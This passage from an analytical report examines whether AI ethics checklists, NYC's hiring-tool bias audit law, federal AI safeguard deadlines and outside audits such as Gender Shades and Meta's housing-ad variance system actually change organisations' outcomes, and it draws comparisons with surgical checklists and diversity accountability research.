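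None of this shows what the checklist changed, because every author had to complete it. Perhaps a third of the authors who discussed risks did so only because they knew the question was coming, in which case the checklist achieved a good deal, even if many others left boxes blank. But they might all have written the same paragraph without it, and the published answers would look identical. A blank explanation is also ambiguous, because the author may never have considered the question, or may have considered it carefully and then rushed the form.

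So the analysis has no place on the ladder. It is good evidence that some authors complied only symbolically, and it gives the organisers useful ideas for improving the form. Testing whether the form works would require a comparison, which a conference could arrange more easily than a company. The organisers could ask a random half of authors the question about risks when they begin a submission, then have readers who don't know which authors were asked judge how well each paper deals with risk.

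### More awareness, with little time to use it

Industry practice has changed since companies began adopting these tools. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and a few who believed their work raised no such issues. More recent studies mostly find people who know about these issues. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is better evidence than most because it comes from the same people both times.

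Companies have also created jobs for this work, including ethics specialists and responsible AI engineers. In studies since 2023, many practitioners now use set procedures for fairness testing instead of relying on noticing bias by chance, and some teams consider possible bias while still defining the problem. Teams now adapt fairness checklists to their own projects, which few did in 2020. Good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets.

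Greater use of these tools matters because a team that tests for bias every month has more chances to find it than a team that waits for a complaint. But the ladder concerns the results of using the tools, not how much people use them. Growing awareness belongs near the first rung, but knowing that fairness matters does not mean a developer will spot a particular error in a particular file. It is also unclear whether the tools caused this awareness, which practitioners often attribute to company policies, public debate or European privacy law.

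The comparison over time also has a weakness. Apart from a few follow-ups, the later studies interviewed different people, and some of these studies recruited fairness specialists. As companies hire more specialists, researchers will find it easier to interview them, and the field will seem to improve faster than the average team does.

A lack of expertise is one of two barriers that each appear in more than 120 of the 161 studies. Some practitioners have tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex from their data, which does little when other columns contain much of the same information. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Used this way, a toolkit can help developers overlook a problem. The vendor of the tenant score, for example, could report equal selection rates and leave out unequal false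 positive rates.

The other barrier is a lack of support from the organisation. People who work on responsible AI often have to fit into the product team's schedule, so they do a quick check for bias when they would prefer a thorough one. Leaders resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The problem tends to be worse at start-ups, which are trying to survive and have no specialist team. Companies that consult users usually do so after settling the main features, when a tenant's objection to being scored at all would come too late to be useful.

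More than 100 studies also mention tools that are too general for the work at hand. This problem may be getting worse, because most of the research concerns systems that make predictions, such as credit or tenant scores, and practitioners find it harder to say what a fair output is when a system can write almost anything. The students in Johnson and Heidari's class had the same trouble with the general-purpose chatbot, because they had to state the system's purpose on a form and people can use a chatbot for almost anything.

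Several of these barriers can keep developers who notice a problem from deciding to act on it. A better checklist might help an engineer find the dismissed eviction cases, but it can't provide more time before launch or a colleague who understands fairness measures. Some organisations in finance, healthcare and recruitment, which already face rules on privacy and discrimination, have made fairness testing a formal requirement. The few studies of these organisations in the review found that they rarely provided training or systematic support for the testing, so it stayed improvised.

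## Whether legal duties change what organisations do

A manager who won't give an engineer two weeks to check the eviction data might allow it if the alternative were a fine. Two legal duties have been in force long enough to show whether this happens. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and a White House memorandum gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their riskiest uses of AI or stop those uses. Some organisations changed what they were doing, but others decided that the duty didn't apply to them, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they were right.

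### An audit that nobody can fail

New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the text of Local Law 144, covers employers and employment agencies that use software to score, classify or recommend job candidates, or employees seeking promotion. Before using such a tool, they must have had an independent auditor examine it for bias within the past year and have posted a summary of the results on their website. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and say which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

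The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. No result counts as a fail, so an employer whose tool selects black women at half the rate of white men complies with this law by publishing the figure. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the idea was that employers would want fairer tools because candidates could avoid those with bad figures and other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

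But publication also gives an employer with bad figures a reason to break the law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum annual penalty at $547,500 (365 days at $1,500), though the law doesn't say whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that hiding the audit carried less financial risk. The federal government's retreat from the four-fifths rule has weakened the threat of a lawsuit, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

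Employers also have a lawful way to avoid the audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and a written test 20%. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit. If the employer raises the score's weight to 42% and lowers the interview's to 38%, it needs an audit for the same software.

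This works only if the employer really considers all three together. If the score decides who gets an interview, the employer is relying on the score alone at that stage. But candidates can't see how an employer weighs the three, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether the law covers it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

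Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
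| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The missing documents don't prove that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that the law doesn't cover. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the law allows and the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. Other explanations reflect worse on the employer. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report where nobody would find it, or may have seen the results and decided not to publish them.

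Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. Outsiders can count how many employers have visibly complied but not how many were required to. Canada's directive on automated decisions has the same problem. Wright and colleagues' sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

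Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 used their discretion to say the law didn't apply to them. Many of them may well be right, and employers that answer a researcher's email are probably not typical. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, its tool wasn't covered.

The published documents weren't much use to job seekers either. Students often clicked through more than fifteen pages and found nothing. Of the documents they flagged as possible audits, only 31% were audits, and the rest included privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a candidate who understood an impact ratio of 0.85 wouldn't know whether the employer's human recruiters did better, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure the recruiters' results.

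### What the published audits measured

The 18 employers posted 13 different audit reports, because some posted the same one. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine (about 2%) were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also say that 96% were above 0.8, which doesn't match their count.

The small number of low ratios could mean that the tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, and didn't answer when the researchers asked about it. It may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

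Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 2%, which was the share of individual ratios below 0.8. The 13 earlier reports had about 30 ratios each, and nine ratios in total were low. If those nine were scattered at random, about half the reports would have at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons that included race, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

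These figures depend on the data behind them, and auditors may use "test data" when an employer hasn't collected enough real results. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some audits, it consisted of fake applicants with scores from a random number generator. Apart from chance, random scores will be the same for men and women, however the tool scores real applicants. Another audit based on test data displayed its results on a dashboard where every light was green.

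Most reports used real applicants, but an employer may pool its results with those of other employers using the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the video-interview company HireVue, and these audits seem to contain results from the same calculations. Pooling gives the auditor more data, which helps with small groups. But employers set different cut-offs, so a company that rejects everyone below the 90th percentile could publish reassuring figures that mostly describe companies with lower cut-offs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own worked example appears to merge different jobs and employers.

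The most common problem is missing data on applicants' race or sex. Some of this data was missing in 83% of the audits, and a few audits lacked it for more than half of applicants. The law lets auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation if they report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

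*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

If all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to one group, that group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected them all and highest if it selected them all. Dividing these two limits by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants didn't give their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio 0.64. If the tool selected them all instead, the rate would be 85 ÷ 140, or 61%, and the ratio 1.21. A tool that passes comfortably could therefore put women at a serious disadvantage or give them a modest advantage.

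On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the extremes are unlikely, since the missing applicants won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. A ratio of 0.9 therefore means little when a large share of applicants is missing, though neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

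The law also lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids erratic ratios based on a few people, but often leaves results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants unreported.

The audits also can't show whether the tools became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In those pairs, the reports often used data from different periods and didn't record whether the vendor had changed the tool, so an improved ratio might have come from a better model or from different applicants.

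### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city made its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection responsible for enforcement. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to compensate. She said it had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

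A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law. A candidate who gets no notice doesn't know that a tool scored her, so the worst breaches are among the least likely to produce a complaint.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), the department received two complaints in that time. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

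The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. The department had an official workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but mostly used neither.

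The gap between one and 17 is good evidence that the department's checks were superficial. It is weaker evidence about employers, because the 17 were potential breaches that nobody has fully investigated. All 32 companies had also published something, so the comparison left out employers that had published nothing, which are the harder and probably more important cases.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find breaches without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though their account largely agrees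 with DLA Piper's.

Wright and colleagues say the law gave the department no power to look for breaches, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could have done so and rarely did. The council's text allows the city's lawyers to go to court to correct a violation, which suggests that the main obstacle to enforcement was a shortage of staff and expertise, or of willingness.

Enforcement may now change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research division. Algorithmic decisions are among the department's priorities, and WilmerHale advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.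 New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The first two years are therefore a poor guide to what the law could do with a more active regulator.

### Employers that gave up their tools

Some employers responded to the law by using less AI. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that people had described giving up AI processes (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*).

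The clearest sign that the law changed a hiring process, which is the third rung of the ladder, comes from one survey reply and one lawyer's conversations. They can't show how common this was. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good in this way, by making employers stop and ask what a tool does and whether they need it. People who favour starting from principles want organisations to ask the same questions.

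It is much less clear whether candidates benefited. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would go back to hiring through alumni associations and word of mouth, which in private equity and investment banking has tended to favour people from similar backgrounds. A candidate whom a biased tool would have rejected benefits if a fair-minded recruiter reads her application, but not if the recruiter never hears of her. The law makes this hard to check, because an employer that drops its tool also stops publishing selection rates.

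### Federal agencies with a year to comply

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum by Vought (2025), gave federal agencies 365 days to document minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run. Unlike New York's duty, the federal one required an agency that could not comply for a particular use to stop that use safely.

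AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, such as access to housing, credit or a government service. Having a person approve the decision doesn't remove the label. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, which somebody in the agency who didn't work on the system must review;
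- monitor the system for harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight;
- offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

The official who accepts the remaining risk must sign the assessment. As in New York, there is no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, but an agency must stop using AI whose risks it can't properly reduce.

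FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes 28 agencies' compliance shortly after the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to document, filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including systems that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment.

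Those four are probably the best evidence in this section that a required process changed which systems an organisation used. They changed status around a deadline that would otherwise have required documented safeguards. But FedScoop doesn't give the department's reasons, and the department may have planned to retire some of them anyway. Any that only moved back a stage could return once the paperwork is ready. The 90 completed entries are weaker evidence, because a department can fill in a field about monitoring even if the monitoring never catches a mistake.

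Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some uses. The Department of Energy had listed two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact: Microsoft's Copilot for office work and a tool for building similar assistants. In April it reclassified both, so the minimum practices no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a system for managing records. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use still didn't meet every requirement.

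These relabelling decisions may well be correct, although they look suspicious so close to a deadline. An assistant that summarises meetings is seldom the principal basis for denying somebody a benefit, and the agencies may have been too cautious the first time. Relabelling a system that screens benefit claims would be more worrying. The label alone isn't enough to judge by, because Copilot could also summarise an applicant's file for an official who reads nothing else.

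Several agencies said they had complied, but their own inventories did not clearly show this. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review had not been completed and that monitoring procedures were still in progress. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop reported, and didn't answer its questions. Some may have posted updates since then. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching their biometric data against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had been working on similar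 requirements for about two years, since a Biden administration memorandum of March 2024.

### The cheapest way out

Both duties left organisations several ways to avoid the required steps.

| Way out | New York employers | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the duty doesn't apply | An employer decides that the score doesn't outweigh its other criteria. | An agency decides that the AI isn't a principal basis for a decision. |
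| Reclassifying a use | An employer changes the weight it gives the score. | Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled uses as not high-impact. |
| Getting a waiver | None available. | An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. |
| Doing nothing | The regulator relied on complaints and received two in two years. | Some agencies had posted no update after the deadline. |

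Agencies have hardly used waivers, which look like the most obvious loophole. In the autumn of 2025, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 agency compliance plans. Most described a process for granting waivers, and none recorded one being granted. After the April deadline, FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact.

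One explanation is that agencies rarely need waivers. Another is that waivers are more trouble than the alternatives. To grant one, the chief AI officer must assess the particular system's risks and explain in writing why the requirement would increase risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify it again every year and publish a summary. Moving a system off the high-impact list takes less work. The agency must explain the decision in writing and publish a summary if the system belongs to a category that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, such as certain uses in healthcare, but it doesn't have to renew the decision every year.

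In New York, an employer can decide that the law doesn't apply to it with even less effort, because it can do so privately and without giving reasons. If organisations choose the easiest way to avoid a legal duty, that would explain why 23 of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues said the law didn't apply to them, while few agencies have granted waivers. The comparison is rough, since employers and agencies differ in many other ways, and some of the 23 may have had no hiring software.

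A regulator could make it harder for employers to avoid audits by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that reduces a candidate's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. The employer with the 40% score would then need an audit. Wright and colleagues also want employers to send audits to a central collection in a standard format. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public collection too, which would stop employers from quietly replacing an old audit with a new one. But a collection of audits wouldn't reveal employers that wrongly thought they were exempt. To find them, the city would have to require any employer that uses hiring software and considers itself exempt to state publicly why. The department could then check a sample of these statements without waiting for a complaint.

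Publicity alone also has limits in the federal case. Anyone can read that the Department of Energy changed a label, but M-25-21 gives the public no rights. A person harmed by a relabelled system can't sue an agency for breaking the memorandum and would have to show that the agency broke another law.

These results, especially those from New York, fit Lauren Edelman's account of how organisations interpret vague duties for themselves. But the Veterans Affairs case offers some support for required processes. The department had a deadline, a public list of its systems and an instruction to stop using any that didn't comply, and it took four uses out of deployment.

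### Europe and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and what they will do if it happens, and then notify a regulator. A private employer that uses a hiring tool generally doesn't have to do this. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, organisations would have had only four months' experience of the duty by December 2026, too little to show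 whether it changes their decisions.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law for private companies that use AI in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other services. As passed, it would have covered a tool like the tenant score. It required most of these companies to assess their systems every year and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If a company followed the listed steps, courts would presume it had taken reasonable care, though the state's attorney general could try to rebut this. In 2025, while businesses pressed for changes to the law, the legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, so there are no results yet. The presumption would give companies a strong reason to complete the assessments, but it would also make it easier for a court to accept a complete file as proof of care, much as Edelman found with employers' diversity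 policies.

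## Where checklists, accountability and measurement improved outcomes

Completed paperwork is weak evidence of what happened to the people concerned, but in surgery, employment and a couple of technology cases, someone also measured the results. Supporters of checklists usually cite surgery, where a one-page list appeared to cut deaths by almost half. A later, much larger study found little or no benefit, and comparing the two gives some idea of when a checklist is likely to work.

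### A checklist read aloud in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site, checked that any antibiotics had been given within the past hour, introduced themselves by name and role, and counted the sponges and needles after the operation.

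| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,733 | 3,955 |
| Died in hospital within 30 days | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Had a major complication | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Had an infection at the site of surgery | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Received antibiotics correctly | 56.1% | 82.6% |
| Received all six safety steps that the study tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |

The falls in deaths and complications are very unlikely to be due to chance. Changes in antibiotic use are plausibly part of the cause, because three hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients, and infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

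Another hospital's results are harder to explain. Its staff completed all six tracked steps for 94% of patients before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Other checklist items, such as the team briefing, may have helped. The Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know they are being studied, may also have contributed. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, which is some evidence against a Hawthorne effect, but they had no comparison hospitals. They kept the study under a year, too short for general progress in surgery to produce such a large change.

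The hospitals also received much more than a checklist. Each had a local leader, the support of its administration, and a trained data collector with no other duties. Before introducing the checklist, the researchers told each leader where that hospital was falling short. Staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the main investigators visited every site.

### Why Ontario's results were different

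Thousands of hospitals took up or expressed interest in the checklist, and Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

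The checklist may still have helped. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, and the results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. But a study this large would have detected an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

Ontario's patients had less to gain from the checklist because few were likely to die. About 61% had same-day surgery and a fifth had eye operations. Even in the earlier study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance. But the mix of patients is only part of the explanation, because complications at those four hospitals did fall significantly, and deaths did not fall significantly even among Ontario's higher-risk patients, such as those admitted for emergencies.

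Some teams may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals themselves reported using the list for at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reported that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted those figures. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. Part of that difference probably arises because teams skip paperwork when a patient is already in serious danger.

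Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study, the studies that found large effects combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much broader set of checks. They also suggest the checklist may be less effective than the early research indicated, because hospitals that improve are more likely to publish their results.

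Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, concluded that surgical checklists did not consistently reduce complications. In one American study it covers, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, while deaths barely changed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies from 2009 to 2021, lists no randomised trials, so the same doubts about whether checklists caused the improvements apply to most of this evidence.

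A checklist probably saves lives where staff often miss important steps and somebody helps them change how they work. Ontario's ministry published how often hospitals used the checklist, which gave hospitals a reason to raise that number whether or not their patients had fewer infections.

### Making somebody responsible for who becomes a manager

Surgeons largely agree on what should happen before an operation, but American employers that wanted more women and black people in management had no agreed set of measures and tried many different ones. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined seven of these measures at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. It combined the workforce figures that employers report to the federal government each year with a survey of which measures each workplace had adopted and when.

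| Approach | Measures | Change in who held management jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Make somebody responsible | Affirmative action plans, diversity committees, diversity staff | The broadest increases in diversity |
| Reduce managers' bias | Diversity training, rating managers on diversity | No increase |
| Reduce employees' isolation | Networking and mentoring programmes | Modest increases |

White women gained the most and black men the least. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring all worked better at workplaces that had also made someone responsible for progress.

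Kalev and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the sociology of organisations. When everyone shares responsibility for a new goal and no one has it as their main job, people go on as before. For example, university departments replaced informal hiring with open advertisements, but department heads still asked friends to suggest candidates. A committee or a specialist can keep checking the figures, work out why they aren't changing and change how the organisation recruits.

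The rules of the period required federal contractors to go further by comparing their workforce with the local labour market every year, setting goals and a timetable, and giving a member of staff the authority, resources and access to top management to pursue them. According to earlier research that Kalev and colleagues cite, employers almost never reached their goals, which were wildly optimistic, but setting them still had a positive effect.

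Practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' workshops wanted their companies to judge managers partly on fairness, but in the employment study, rating managers on diversity had no effect by itself. The vendor of the tenant score could likewise rate every product manager on fairness and see no improvement unless somebody had the job of following up bad ratings and the power to change a product.

This evidence is also limited because employers chose which measures to adopt, and a company that creates a diversity post may have become more committed to diversity in other ways at the same time. The federal figures group nearly all management jobs together, so they can't show whether anyone reached top management. They also count who holds the jobs but don't measure whether each promotion was fair.

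Kalev and Dobbin's later study, *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, had broadly similar results. It followed more than 800 firms for over three decades and found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while diversity task forces, mentoring, and recruitment programmes led by managers did much better. This supports Edelman's suspicion of paperwork, but it also shows that some organisations changed who got the jobs.

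### What happened after researchers named three companies

Outsiders can also push a company to act by publishing its errors. Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. It named the companies and reported error rates separately for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women.

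Raji and Buolamwini retested the software in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points depending on the company. Overall error rates also fell, so the companies hadn't narrowed the gap by making the software worse for everyone else.

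Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. These misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, compared with 8.66% and 6.60% of everyone in the test. These error rates make it more likely that publicity caused the improvement at the three companies in the original audit. But Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results for comparison, so their products may have been improving too, from a worse start.

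The figures show a change in deployed products, the third rung of the ladder, soon after an outside measurement. They are too old to describe current face-analysis software. The repeat test used the same photographs, which made the results easy to compare but also meant that companies could have prepared for those photographs in particular.

New York's hiring audits also rely on publicity, but they set no target, and each employer publishes its own results. The face-analysis companies couldn't withhold a bad result, and customers could compare them with their rivals. It also helped that wrong answers were easy to recognise. Accuracy doesn't settle whether software should guess anyone's sex, though, and the study didn't track whether people were treated better.

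### How Meta measures who sees a housing advertisement

Meta, which owns Facebook, made a more unusual commitment by agreeing to numerical limits on how far its software could skew the audience for housing ads. A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses which users are eligible to see the ad, but Meta's software picks which of them do, partly by predicting who will click.

In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's advertising software used information about race, sex and other protected characteristics, which skewed the audience for housing ads. Meta settled within a week. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the company paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law then allowed, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and agreed to build a "Variance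 Reduction System".

Variance here means the gap between the people who could have seen an advertisement and the people who did. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the calculation. For each group, Meta works out two shares:

- The eligible share. Of all the advertisements that eligible users saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, this is the percentage seen by members of the group.
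- The delivered share. Of all the times Meta showed this particular advertisement, this is the percentage when it showed it to a member of the group.

The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the letting company advertises a flat and Meta shows the advertisement as follows.

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
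|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Black | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 12% | 3 |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 1 |

The differences add up to 20. The formula halves this total because every misdirected showing counts twice, once in one group's surplus and once in another's shortfall, so the variance is 10%. Meta would have to redirect a tenth of the showings to match the eligible shares.

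Each time a user could see an advertisement, advertisers compete in an automatic auction, and Meta normally bids on their behalf. The system measures the variance while an advertisement runs, then raises or lowers the landlord's bid to bring the audience closer to the eligible shares. Meta takes users' sex from what they report and estimates race from surname and postcode, but the part of the software that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex.

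### Targets and an outside reviewer

Meta and the government agreed on targets that rose in three steps during 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set them out in a letter to the court. The table lists the targets for advertisements that Meta showed more than 1,000 times, and the result for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Share of housing advertisements with | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
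|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also beat the slightly lower targets for all advertisements with at least 300 showings.

Guidehouse, a consultancy, reviewed Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and pays the firm, though the Justice Department had to approve the choice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the court would settle any dispute over what information Meta had to provide.

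Guidehouse recalculated the results and got exactly Meta's figures, but this mainly confirms the arithmetic, because both calculations used totals Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data and checked whether small samples or missing information could have lifted the results above the targets. It concluded that Meta's margin was too large for that. However, it couldn't check the underlying counts in Meta's systems, and it received no information about costs.

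### What an independent test found

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran the same advertisement twice, labelling one copy as housing to switch the system on. They advertised other things, such as university courses, golf and a hair product, because Meta's rules forbid running a housing advertisement without the label. They made 18 comparisons for race and 18 for sex.

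Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons.

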